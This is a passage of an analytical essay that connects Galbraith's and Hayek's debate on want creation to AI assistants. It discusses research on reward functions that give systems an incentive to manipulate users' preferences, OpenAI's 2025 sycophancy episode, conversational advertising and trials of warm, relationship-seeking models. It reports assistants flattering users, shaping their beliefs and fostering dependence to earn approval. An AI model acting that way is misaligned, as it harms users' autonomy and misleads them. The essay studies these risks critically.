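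Hayek conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have "some validity" if the producer could deliberately determine what consumers will want. He was confident that no producer could, but he gave no measurements. He was also thinking of a market where many sellers address the same public and people can see what others have chosen, so his denial doesn't settle whether a different kind of seller, such as the maker of an AI assistant, could determine what its users want.

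Galbraith's case against production as a whole does not depend on any producer having that much power. Suppose twenty car firms advertise against one another, and together their advertising leaves everybody wanting a newer car. Production is then creating the wants it satisfies, although no single firm causes or intends this. Galbraith's note about by-products describes something very similar.

Hayek's condition matters much more for the argument from user choice, because that argument defends particular assistants and its third premise requires that the seller has not created its users' wants.

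The American economist Murray Rothbard, another critic of Galbraith, asked why firms pay for market research if they can make people want whatever they produce. This challenges the view that advertisers are all-powerful. But a firm with limited influence over people's wants would still need research to find out which wants it can create cheaply and which aren't worth trying to create.

Market research has a place in Galbraith's later account of corporate power, *The New Industrial State* (1967). There he contrasted what he called the accepted sequence and the revised sequence. In the accepted sequence, consumers' preferences come first. Firms offer their products, sell what they can, discount the rest and try to do better next time. In the revised sequence, a large firm starts from what its engineers can make, carries out market research and decides what it would like to produce. It then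 uses advertising and consumer credit to make sure that people buy the product.

Galbraith traced this reversal to technology. Cars and jet aircraft require years of coordinated work before the first sale, and a firm that has committed so much money wants assurance that people will buy the product. The New York Review of Books's account of the book described advertising as a way to make demand reliable enough for a corporation to plan ahead. Want creation was mostly a by-product of competition in the note to *The Affluent Society*, but here it is part of the corporation's plan. If firms generally succeeded in creating wants, they would come close to meeting Hayek's condition.

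In an essay for The Nation, *This 50 Year-Old Economics Book Helps Explain the Corporate Republic*, Galbraith's son, the economist James K. Galbraith, credits firms with considerable but imperfect success in managing demand for their products. He says Boeing would not have built its 787 Dreamliner if it had doubted that it could sell the aircraft. That is surely true, but it is weak evidence that anyone managed the customers' tastes, because Boeing may simply have understood what airlines needed. He adds that his father tolerated the practice, since manipulating affluent people's tastes in unimportant goods is not the gravest of social ills.

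Textbook writers answered Galbraith with the Edsel, a car that Ford promoted and the public refused to buy, but one failure shows only that Ford could not sell everything it made. In his introduction to the fortieth-anniversary edition of *The Affluent Society*, Galbraith remarked that the Edsel seemed to have disappeared from the textbooks. Broader historical verdicts don't settle the question either. Digitopoly (2017) judged, with fifty years' hindsight, that Galbraith's worries about corporate power were largely wrong. James K. Galbraith complains that critics took the later decline of particular firms as proof that their power had never existed. A firm may lose its market because rivals build better cars, in which case its decline is little evidence of how far its advertising could change what people wanted.

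### What television advertising does to sales

*TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021) provides better evidence. It matches records of television advertisements with weekly sales in 12,671 stores for 288 large American brands of packaged consumer goods, including soft drinks and beer, between 2010 and 2014. Firms advertise more when and where they expect people to buy, so the study adjusts for each store's usual sales, the time of year, national trends, prices and rivals' advertising. Without these adjustments, a comparison of advertising and sales would be misleading.

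The remaining variation came largely from how stations sell airtime. Advertisers buy most of it long in advance, often in bulk, and late buyers must take the slots that are left. So a brand may advertise heavily in one city and lightly in another in the same week, for reasons that have little to do with how much people in each city want the product.

The model treats past advertising as a stock that shrinks by a tenth each week. An advertisement counts fully in the week when it runs, 90% in the next week, 81% in the week after that, and so on for a year. If Q is the quantity sold, A is the stock of the brand's own advertising and p is its price, the core of the model is

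log Q = β log(1 + A) + α log p + adjustments

β is approximately the advertising elasticity, the percentage by which sales rise, now and later, when current advertising rises by 1%. The median across brands was 0.014 and the mean was 0.023. At the median, permanently doubling a brand's advertising would raise its sales by only about 1%. For two-thirds of the brands, the effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero. At the median, a 1% price cut went with about 1.6% more sales, more than a hundred times the response to 1% more advertising.

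As a check, the researchers compared counties on either side of the borders between television markets, where neighbours see different amounts of advertising. The median barely changed. Removing the adjustments for place, season and trend roughly doubled it, to 0.030. This difference matters for Galbraith's evidence, which was a broad relationship between what firms spend on making goods and what they spend on creating desire for them. The same relationship would also appear if firms advertised most where people already wanted to buy.

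Galbraith had also treated the size of advertising budgets as a sign of advertising's importance. Yet Shapiro and colleagues found that more than 80% of brands were losing money on advertising at the margin, and that only about a third made back what they spent on it overall. They suggest that some managers overestimate what advertising does, and that others fear for their careers if they reveal that it doesn't pay. Firms can evidently spend billions on advertising without persuading many people.

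Older estimates were higher. In 1980s experiments that randomly varied how much advertising households saw, the average elasticity for established products was 0.05. Reviews of published studies put the figure above 0.15, though journals' preference for striking results may have inflated it. Even at 0.15, a brand that doubled its advertising would increase its sales by only about 11%. That increase could be worth a lot of money, but an effect of this size is far from determining what people want.

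For established brands, the evidence favours Hayek on the power of individual producers, but it is much weaker evidence about Galbraith's claim that production as a whole creates wants. Shapiro and colleagues warn that their results need not apply to new products, which Galbraith thought needed advertising most. They measured what happens when a familiar brand advertises somewhat more or less, which cannot show how people came to want soft drinks in the first place. They also did not set out to measure emulation.

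Studies of total advertising and total consumption come closer to Galbraith's question, but their results conflict. Richard Schmalensee's work in 1972 suggested that higher consumption leads firms to advertise more, the reverse of Galbraith's claim. Jung and Seldon found partial support for that claim in 1995.

### Changed tastes or new information

An advertisement may raise sales by informing people rather than by changing what they want. The Chicago economists George Stigler and Gary Becker built a general theory on this possibility in their 1977 article *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*. They proposed that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and explain changes in behaviour by changes in prices, incomes, knowledge and skill. They admitted that nobody could prove the proposal directly, but recommended it because economists who can invoke a change in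 taste whenever a prediction fails can account for any behaviour without explaining it.

In Stigler and Becker's account, people ultimately want basic things, such as health, distinction or the enjoyment of music, and use the goods they buy, along with time and skill, to produce them. Suppose an hour of listening gives a beginner 1 unit of enjoyment and an experienced listener 3. The experienced listener will probably spend more time on music, although both value a unit of enjoyment equally, because her past listening has made her better at producing it. Stigler and Becker could therefore explain why Hayek's reader enjoys Jane Austen without saying that school changed her tastes.

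They discussed Galbraith by name and argued that we need not assume that advertising changes tastes. It changes what people know, or think they know, about a product. Someone who doesn't know whether a berry is poisonous will not treat it as food, and telling her it is safe changes her behaviour but not her liking for food.

If Stigler and Becker are right, a dependence effect in the strict sense never occurs, but much of Galbraith's worry remains. When a mouthwash firm persuades a man that others have noticed his breath, on Stigler and Becker's theory it changes only his beliefs, not his taste for social approval. If the belief is false, his purchase is no better evidence that the mouthwash benefits him than if the firm had changed his tastes.

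Galbraith's argument about emulation also holds if tastes are fixed. If people have a fixed taste for distinction, and distinction depends on owning better things than the neighbours, a general rise in production can leave everyone as distinguished as before. Stigler and Becker challenge Galbraith's psychology, but his conclusion about welfare does not depend entirely on it.

The American economist Herbert Gintis took nearly the opposite view in a series of papers in the early 1970s. He treated preferences as endogenous, meaning that they change with the economic system that is supposed to serve them. In his view, schools, workplaces and communities, as well as advertising, shape what people want and what they become able to enjoy. Policymakers cannot, for example, design schooling simply to satisfy the preferences of the people it affects, because schooling helps form those preferences.

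Gintis's view supports Galbraith's suspicion of wants that economists take as given, but it also creates a problem for his case for public spending. If preferences depend on institutions in general, the public libraries and parks that Galbraith wanted to expand will create wants too. A child who grows up next to a good library will want books that she would not otherwise have wanted. The origin of a want alone is therefore not a reason to favour public spending over private spending. Galbraith would need to judge what the libraries and the mouthwash do for people, which is the same kind of judgement that Hayek made about literature.

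Advertising has also changed since all four economists wrote. *The Prosperous Society*, a podcast series on the economics of AI from Mobile Dev Memo, a voice from the advertising trade, was released in full on 4 July 2026 and takes Galbraith as its main opponent. It grants that the dependence effect had explanatory power in 1958, when television showed everyone the same detergent advertisements, but argues that personalised advertising mostly directs demand that already exists. When a platform sees that someone plays strategy games on her phone and pays for extras inside them, it shows her a similar game because it predicts that she will pay again. With millions of apps on sale, she would almost certainly not have found that game by herself. The series argues that most digital products depend more on finding preferences than on creating them, without claiming that persuasion has vanished.

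Matching of this kind helps people find obscure products that are useful to them. But the player's purchase record does not show that her demand arose independently of the industry. Earlier games and advertisements may have created the habit that the platform now detects, in which case the platform is directing a want that the same industry produced.

*The Prosperous Society* also points out that a handful of very high spenders can determine whether a campaign makes money. An average effect close to zero, like the one Shapiro and colleagues measured for television, could therefore hide a large effect on a few people. Sales figures alone cannot show whether the advertising created those people's wants or reached people who already had them. To find out, researchers would have to show the advertisements to a randomly chosen group, withhold them from another, and follow both long enough to see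 whose wants had grown.

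## How an assistant can come to create the wants it serves

A platform that recommends mobile games can make money just by predicting what a player will buy, but a system trained to satisfy the same person over many encounters may also score well by changing what satisfies her. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and in training it scored higher by soothing her worries than by urging her to eat well. So it soothes her, and she eats fast food without guilt. In the end she is truly satisfied, though she might have been horrified by this outcome when she made her original request.

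### A model of a person who can change

Researchers often describe a system that acts step by step as a Markov decision process. At each step the system takes an action, the world moves from one state to another, and a reward function scores what happened. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total score. The same reward function scores every step, so the person it represents never changes in the model, like the fixed user in Collina and colleagues' proofs.

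Carroll and colleagues remove that restriction in what they call a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. They add the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers anything that affects how she judges a step, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ as well as the world. The model has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world
- Θ, the person's possible cognitive states
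- A, the actions open to the system
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that the world moves from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′ when the system takes action a
- R(s, a, s′; θ), the score that the person would give this step if she were in state θ

Because θ includes beliefs, the model applies whether or not Stigler and Becker were right that advertising changes only what people believe. Carroll and colleagues would prefer not to count a change in belief alone as a change in what someone wants, but they point out that current methods of learning from people's feedback mix the two.

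If θ can change, someone has to decide which θ should do the scoring. Developers could score each step by the person's state at the time:

R(s₀, a₀, s₁; θ₀) + R(s₁, a₁, s₂; θ₁) + R(s₂, a₂, s₃; θ₂) + …

Or they could score every step by the state she started in:

R(s₀, a₀, s₁; θ₀) + R(s₁, a₁, s₂; θ₀) + R(s₂, a₂, s₃; θ₀) + …

Carroll and colleagues call these totals real-time reward and initial reward, and compare them with six other objectives. The two formulas differ only in the subscripts on θ, but they can favour opposite policies.

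### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them puts him in an influenced state, in which he believes them and wants more. Doing nothing returns him to his natural state. The table shows how he scores each action in each state.

| Bob's state | System shows conspiracy theories | System does nothing |
|---|---|---|
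| Natural | −100 | +10 |
| Influenced | +100 | −100 |

Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and the system acts three times. If it shows him conspiracy theories every time, he hates them the first time and welcomes them the next two.

| Policy over three steps | Scored by Bob's state at each step | Scored by natural Bob | Scored by influenced Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always show conspiracy theories | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 | −300 | +300 |
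| Always do nothing | +30 | +30 | −300 |

Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist earns a real-time reward of 100 over three steps, while leaving him alone earns 30. The result is very bad by his original standards, because natural Bob doesn't want conspiracy material even if he later comes to believe it. Over H steps, influence earns 100(H − 2) and doing nothing earns 10H, so influence earns less over two steps but more from three steps onward. Over ten steps, the totals are 800 and 100.

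The two scores of +100 are very close to what Galbraith had in mind. The satisfaction they record is real, but the system itself produced the want, and real-time reward counts that satisfaction in full.

Carroll and colleagues answer two possible defenses of real-time reward. The first is that Bob is better off overall, but adding the scores assumes we can compare satisfaction between Bob's two states, which philosophers dispute. The second is that natural Bob's −100 should have been larger if he minded so much. But if natural Bob could raise his objection to outweigh everything that followed, influenced Bob could raise his demand in reply, and the two could go on outbidding each other indefinitely.

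The same payoffs also fit a much more welcome kind of influence. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She resents the nudges while she is tired but wants more of them once she has energy. Many people would object to what happens to Bob and approve of what happens to Diana, but the two cases have the same mathematical model, so no rule based only on that model can separate them. Hayek's schoolchildren, who learn to love novels they would never have asked for, are more like Diana.

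A theorem extends the argument beyond single examples. It covers a person with two possible cognitive states who cannot go back once the system has influenced her (Bob can go back, so strictly the theorem does not cover him). Suppose the system could earn a higher average score per step after influencing her than it ever could without doing so. Then, if developers train the system to maximise real-time reward over a long enough period, every best policy influences her, because the loss from influencing her is limited while the gain keeps accumulating. If the system lost 500 points once by influencing her and then earned 2 extra points a step, it would recover the loss after 250 steps.

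### Locking a preference in

Scoring everything by Bob's original preferences would protect him if he starts in his natural state, because the best policy would be to do nothing. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when developers first learn his preferences, the best policy is to show him conspiracy theories for ever. If he drifted back to his natural state, the system would influence him again, against his wishes at the time, because only his original preferences count. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again every few months might not help, because he will ask for more of the same as long as he is in the influenced state.

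They give the more ordinary case of a therapy chatbot. Its developers fit it to a user called Charlie while he still approves of his unhealthy habits of thought. The chatbot keeps encouraging those habits, even though Charlie would have come to question them on his own.

An assistant that serves a person's original preferences can even have a reason to change that person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although poetry would not make him happy and he is doing nothing to pursue it. An assistant that scores everything by this ambition will push him into poetry. When he finds that he hates it, the assistant keeps him at it because his former self would have approved.

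Lock-in matters for the novelist too. If a company permanently set her assistant to be as warm as she said she liked on her first day, nobody could accuse the company of creating that taste, but the fixed setting might still prevent her from outgrowing it.

### What an incentive is

Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with a system that always does nothing. A scoring rule creates an incentive for influence if every best policy under it makes the person's cognitive state develop differently than it would have without the system. Because the definition doesn't require intent and includes accidental side effects, a company can create such an incentive without wanting to, as can a system with nothing resembling a plan.

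The theorem proves that the incentive exists under its assumptions, not that any assistant on sale acts on it. Real users may be much harder to change than Bob, training may never find the policy that would change them, and developers usually reward other things as well, such as accuracy. The paper uses tiny examples and assumes that each action's effect on the person is already known. It presents the examples as proof that each objective can fail, and leaves work with real human data to others.

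They regard flattery by language models as consistent with their theory. It is, but an assistant might also flatter people because they have always enjoyed flattery. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to see whether people want more flattery after using the assistant than they did before.

An assistant might change what people want because of how developers train it, because of features that keep customers from leaving, or because advertisers pay for access to its users. These causes involve different people and motives, so evidence about one is of little use in judging the others.

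### Training on approval

Raters compare answers after reading them, when the answers have already had whatever effect they will have on the raters' moods or beliefs. Carroll and colleagues therefore compare this kind of training to scoring by the person's final state. Under that scoring, the system in Bob's example would need only one step instead of three. It would show Bob the conspiracy theory, and influenced Bob would award it 100. In the same way, an answer can earn a high rating by flattering the rater, sounding authoritative or leaving out awkward information, without anyone involved intending this.

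*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how training on user approval went wrong in ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

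OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update, mainly because the users had been so positive. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

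This is OpenAI's own account, written within a week of the events, so its ranking of the causes may be wrong. But nobody there seems to have wanted a flatterer, since the company's written specification for its models already discouraged sycophancy. The case is therefore good evidence that approval can pull an assistant away from its maker's written values.

The episode also bears on the argument from choice. Users in the trial preferred the new model, so OpenAI released it, and a week later called the decision "the wrong call". It added that interpreting users' feedback correctly was its responsibility. If approval were enough to make an assistant's values legitimate, the company would have had nothing to apologise for. A defender of choice can reply that the reactions of a far larger number of users then helped get the update withdrawn within days. On this view, the trial was too small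 and too short, and the market corrected the mistake.

The episode is much weaker evidence that assistants create wants. The update lasted only a few days, and it may simply have satisfied people's existing liking for agreement. The episode casts more doubt on premise 2, that choices show what people prefer, than on premise 3, that their preferences are their own.

In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This is a sensible remedy for flattery that people come to resent. Carroll and colleagues describe clickbait as a similar case, because a recommender that looks only one step ahead will serve it, while one that looks further ahead can detect the loss of trust that follows. Avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

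But a longer horizon also lets training reward slower forms of influence. If persuading someone takes twenty exchanges, a system trained on one exchange at a time has no chance to learn how, but a system trained over months might. Alice's assistant would score extremely well on long-term satisfaction, so OpenAI's remedy would do little against flattery that users gradually learn to like.

### Memory and personas

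A company can also keep customers by building features that make its assistant harder to replace. ChatGPT can remember earlier conversations and follow users' standing instructions about how to behave. In its first statement on the update, OpenAI also said that users would be able to choose from several default personalities, because no single one could suit the 500 million people who then used ChatGPT each week. Defenders of choice should welcome this, since it gives people with different values more options.

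The same features can change what a user wants next. Suppose that after six months the novelist's assistant knows her plot, her characters and her tendency to overuse adverbs. A rival would have to start from nothing, so she now prefers the assistant she has, even if the rival is slightly better. Stigler and Becker would say that her tastes are the same as before and that her hours with this assistant have become more productive. That seems right, because the assistant's memory has made it harder for her to leave without changing what she values in a novel.

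An assistant's persona could have a deeper effect. If a user becomes fond of its warm character and starts to look forward to its company, the product has given her a want she didn't have before. That want may be a good one, like a love of the cello that begins at a free concert, or it may be closer to the mouthwash buyer's anxiety, but the company earns the same subscription either way.

Even asking people which personality they prefer may affect the answer. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) review research from psychology and economics to argue that people form preferences partly through interaction, including the act of choosing. After a choice, people often value the chosen option more and the rejected one less, mostly when their preferences were initially weak or uncertain. This research is about choices in general, but many new users have probably never thought about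 how candid they want software to be, so their first selection from a menu of personalities could help create the taste that the company then records.

Memory can also interact with training. OpenAI reported that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, although the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

People have good reasons to want an assistant that remembers them, so offering memory and personas does not show that a company is trying to make users dependent. The risk is greater if the company trains the assistant directly on how long people keep using it. Carroll and colleagues list engagement and purchases among the outcomes that companies already optimise AI systems for. Alice's developers at least wanted her to be satisfied, whereas a company that rewards retention need not care whether its users are.

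### Advertising inside the conversation

Advertising, Galbraith's main example of want creation, has now reached assistants. OpenAI introduced advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, and by the end of August they were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* (21 October) reports that the advertisements cover 89 countries, with more than 100,000 advertisers so far, and that more than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026) quotes the company as saying that only the Free and Go plans carry advertisements.

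A separate language model, which OpenAI calls the orchestrator, chooses which advertisements to show. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* describes the steps. The orchestrator reads the conversation and writes one or more search queries of its own. The system then retrieves possible advertisements, filters and scores them, and holds an auction among the highest-scoring ones. It may also show no advertisement. If someone asks about a two-day trip to Yosemite and later about a shoe brand's new products, the query might be "shoes appropriate for hiking trip", although the user never connected the two.

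The hiker may well be grateful. She was going to walk in Yosemite and was already curious about shoes, so this looks like the matching that *The Prosperous Society* defends. Other cases are less clear. In AdExchanger's *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You*, an OpenAI engineer says that advertisements can appear even when users have expressed no direct intention to buy anything. Someone who asks how to format a résumé, for example, might see an advertisement for a graphic design platform. He may have needed such a tool without knowing it existed, or he may have been content with a plain résumé until the advertisement made it look inadequate.

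Advertisers receive only aggregate results and never see the conversations or the orchestrator's queries. This protects users' privacy, but it also means that OpenAI, rather than the advertiser, holds most of the knowledge about how to reach a particular person. Galbraith's large corporation, by contrast, did its own market research and planned its own advertising.

OpenAI has adopted rules that answer part of Galbraith's worry. AdExchanger's *In OpenAI’s Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third* lists five principles, including keeping answers independent of advertising and putting users' trust and experience before revenue. The head of engineering for the advertising business told AdExchanger that OpenAI does not use advertisements to keep people on ChatGPT longer. The orchestrator works separately from the model that writes the answers. If users have opted into personalised advertising, it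 also uses information from past conversations that OpenAI classes as nonsensitive. Users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland won't get personalised advertisements at first.

These are OpenAI's own descriptions, and its rules are still changing. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reported in August that the company had changed them four times since March. But if the separation works as OpenAI describes, an advertiser cannot pay to have ChatGPT recommend its product in an ordinary answer, which removes one of the most worrying possibilities.

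The separation matters less once users can talk to the advertisement itself. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which users can talk to after clicking on an advertisement. Digiday's *OpenAI’s new business agents give brands a free way into the conversation* describes a version, free for businesses, that speaks for a brand in a separately labelled chat. OpenAI builds the agent from the business's instructions and product list, and keeps the transcripts. The company's head of monetisation said that shoppers typically compare sizes, colours and prices and then explore related purchases. The label makes clear that the user is dealing with a seller, but unlike a human shop assistant, the agent can answer any number of customers at once without rushing them.

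Google is moving in the same direction with AI Mode, a conversational form of its search engine. In late October, *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) reported that Google was extending ads there to ten more countries and, in the United States, to follow-up questions. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Multiturn Ads* then reported a test in which ads, labelled as sponsored, appeared as late as the fourth follow-up.

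Anthropic, by contrast, used the 2026 Super Bowl to make fun of the idea. In one of its commercials, a man asks a muscular trainer how to get a six-pack and hears a sales pitch for insoles to make him taller. AdExchanger cites estimates that daily downloads of Claude rose from about 63,000 in January to a peak of about 225,000 in mid-February, and that its daily users increased by 11% after the game.

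### Could an assistant meet Hayek's condition?

Hayek's condition was that a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want. He was thinking of producers who sent one message to a large public and learned roughly how well it had worked from sales figures weeks later. An assistant talks to one person, gets a reply within seconds, adjusts what it says next and may remember what worked.

Suppose a seller knows five appeals that can make people want a product, and each works on a different fifth of the population. A television commercial that uses one appeal will persuade a fifth of its audience. An assistant that tries the appeals in turn and watches the response will persuade everybody within five attempts, and in three on average. Real people would be harder to persuade, and many would stop trusting the assistant after the second attempt. But Shapiro and colleagues measured small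 effects for television, which cannot adapt to each viewer, so their results don't show that an assistant's effects would also be small.

Hayek's reasons for doubting producers' power still apply, though less strongly in some cases. He expected rivals' efforts to offset one another. The rise in Claude's downloads suggests that customers respond when one company attacks another's practices, although nobody ran a controlled comparison and the commercials may not have caused the whole rise. If they did, a mass-market advertisement changed what many people wanted, which would fit Galbraith's argument. Rivalry protects users best against things they can see and dislike, such as advertisements, and less well against changes they haven't noticed or have come to welcome.

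His argument also relied on the influence of other consumers. People can see a neighbour's new car, but her conversations with an assistant are private, and if everyone's assistant adapts to its user, her experience is a poor guide to anyone else's. Most users still have friends and relatives whose opinions matter more to them than a chatbot's. They can also compare their experiences in public, and when OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, it thanked everyone who had spoken up.

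The same episode supports Hayek's point about the limits of prediction. OpenAI had standard evaluations, expert testers and a live trial, but still failed to foresee how the public would react to a change in its assistant's manner. If a company can so badly misjudge people's reactions over a single weekend, it is far from able to determine what hundreds of millions of them will want.

So the maker of an assistant has considerably more power over each customer than a 1950s advertiser had, but these facts do not show that it can determine what she wants. That helps the argument from choice less than it might seem. Hayek's condition requires a producer to act deliberately and to succeed, but Premise 3 can fail without either. The developers of Alice's assistant never planned to change her mind about fast food, yet her satisfaction is still poor evidence that they served her well. Similarly,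 a juror who has had several pleasant lunches with the defendant may still be capable of voting to convict, but we would discount his vote to acquit, and by more if the lunches had gone on for months.

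## What studies show about assistants and users' wants

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues report two randomised trials from the United Kingdom that tested whether an assistant's manner changes what its users want. In the longer trial, 2,028 adults, matched to the census on age, gender and race, signed up to talk to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the shorter trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered follow-up questions about a month later.

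Every participant talked to a version of Meta's Llama 3.1, but the researchers varied its manner. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and Kirk and colleagues found a pattern in those numbers that goes with relationship-seeking behavior, such as joking, confiding in the user or claiming to have feelings. Adding this pattern, which they call a steering vector, made the model warmer, and subtracting it made the model colder and more formal. They tested five strengths, from −1 to +1. In tests, the steered model kept its manner when users asked it to change, whereas users can often talk an assistant out of a manner set only by written instructions.

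Participants were randomly assigned a dose, a topic (personal matters or British policy), and a model that either could or could not use summaries of their earlier conversations. Differences between the groups are therefore good evidence of what each change did. But warmer versions of the model were also more sycophantic on standard tests, so flattery may explain part of warmth's apparent effect.

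### Wanting and liking

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish wanting an experience, the drive to continue it, from liking it, the pleasure taken in it. The two usually go together, but a smoker may crave cigarettes more as he enjoys them less. This matters for the argument from choice because a customer who renews a subscription shows that she wants the product, but she may like it less than she once did.

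Participants in the longer trial rated how engaging the model was from 0 to 100 after each conversation. Warm models scored about 11 points higher than cold ones after the first session, but only about 4 points higher by the twentieth. Ratings of the warm models fell by 0.17 points a session while ratings of the cold models rose by 0.19, so people were tiring of the warm models about as fast as they were getting used to the cold ones. A company that compared the two for a day would overestimate how much more its customers would enjoy the warm model a month later.

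Wanting, by contrast, increased. Every Friday, participants said how sad they were that the week's conversations were over. This separation distress was 6 points higher on average with the warm models than with the cold ones. It rose in every group, by about 2 points a week, and faster with the warm models. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Some of them may have been sorry to lose a pleasant, paid routine, but that would not explain why the warm models produced more sadness.

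At the end of the month, participants also said how likely they were to seek companionship from AI in future. People who had used a warm model scored almost 6 points higher than people who had used a cold one, after adjusting for their answers before the trial. After a single session, the difference was about 1 point, which could easily be due to chance.

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a warmth dose of about 0.5, and the warmest version put some people off. Hayek would have expected a limit like this on a producer's power. But it may not restrain companies much, since Kirk and colleagues estimated that the typical model released in 2025 had warmth equivalent to a dose of about 0.28, still below the peak.

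Using a warm model for a month had no discernible effect on psychological or social health. For emotional health, the estimated difference from the cold models was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations, so a large benefit or harm over one month is unlikely. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed policy, but no worse than people who had a single session. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) cites another randomised trial, by Luettgau and colleagues, that also found no lasting benefit to wellbeing.

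### The 23% who wanted more and liked less

Averages can hide people whose wanting and liking diverge, so Kirk and colleagues estimated both trends for each participant and grouped people by whether each trend went up or down.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers regard the 23.0% who wanted the model more while liking it less as showing signals of dependency. This is a much weaker finding than addiction because the sorting depends only on the direction of each trend. It groups someone whose enjoyment fell very slightly and whose sadness rose very slightly with someone who was miserable without the model.

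To show how much warmth adds to the risk, Kirk and colleagues use a measure from epidemiology, the number needed to harm. It is the number of people who must be exposed to something for one more of them to be affected:

number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without it)

The number needed to harm was 23 for warm models compared with cold ones, a difference in risk of about 4.3 percentage points. Combined with the paper's odds ratio, this implies that about 25% of people with a warm model showed the pattern, against about 21% with a cold one. Most of the people who showed the pattern would therefore probably have shown it with either model. The number fell to 11 for people who discussed personal matters with a warm model compared with people who discussed policy with a cold one. That comparison is closer to the difference between a companion app and a work tool. "Harm" here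 means showing the pattern, since the trial found no matching decline in health.

The largest group, 45.2%, came to want and like the model more. A defender of choice can fairly compare them to the concertgoer who learned to love the cello. But their wanting also grew while they used the product, so they are as relevant as the 23.0% to Galbraith's question of where wants come from.

Participants also found the warm and cold models equally helpful. Memory of earlier conversations had mostly null effects, even though participants clearly noticed it. This is some evidence against the idea that an assistant wins people's affection by remembering them. The trial could not test whether memory discourages people from switching, because it offered them no other assistant to switch to. Evidence on persuasion is also mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts a study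 in which messages that AI had tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive with another in which personalisation made little difference.

### Approval of answers that may mislead

Kirk and colleagues paid people to use a model that the researchers had chosen, whereas Sharma and colleagues studied people using an assistant they had picked themselves. Sharma's team of four, two of whom worked at Anthropic, used the company's models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, lead her to adopt value judgements that were not really hers, or lead her to act against her own values. They call this disempowerment potential.

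Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the assistant might badly distort someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

"Potential" means that a conversation made harm possible. Sharma and colleagues compare this to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicine and much of what the patient knows about his illness. The doctor can therefore override the patient's wishes, but a good doctor does not. Similarly, a woman who asks Claude to write a message ending a relationship and sends it unchanged may have said exactly what she meant, though a transcript rarely shows whether she did.

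The researchers therefore looked separately for signs that harm had occurred, such as regret or action on a false belief. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. Some users had sent messages that Claude drafted and then complained that "it wasn't me". They found no signs of distorted value judgements. These figures may well be too low, since people can be misled without realising it, and those who regret taking advice may not tell the assistant.

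The transcripts provide little evidence about whether Claude created the wants it served. Users who received moral verdicts had nearly always asked for them, and most of those conversations stayed at the same level. These users seem to have already wanted to defer to someone. Conversations that might distort a user's beliefs escalated more often, with the user building on each confirmation. But the researchers saw each conversation in isolation, so they couldn't tell whether anyone's desire for confirmation had grown over months.

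Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received an above-average share of thumbs-up. People may prefer such conversations, but because users chose whether to rate, the ratings could differ greatly even if satisfaction were the same. Suppose 80 out of 100 users are satisfied with ordinary conversations, and the same number with conversations that have disempowerment potential. If 10 satisfied and 10 dissatisfied users rate the ordinary ones, approval is 50%. If people who feel vindicated are keener to say so, 20 satisfied and 5 dissatisfied users might rate the others, and approval would be 80%.

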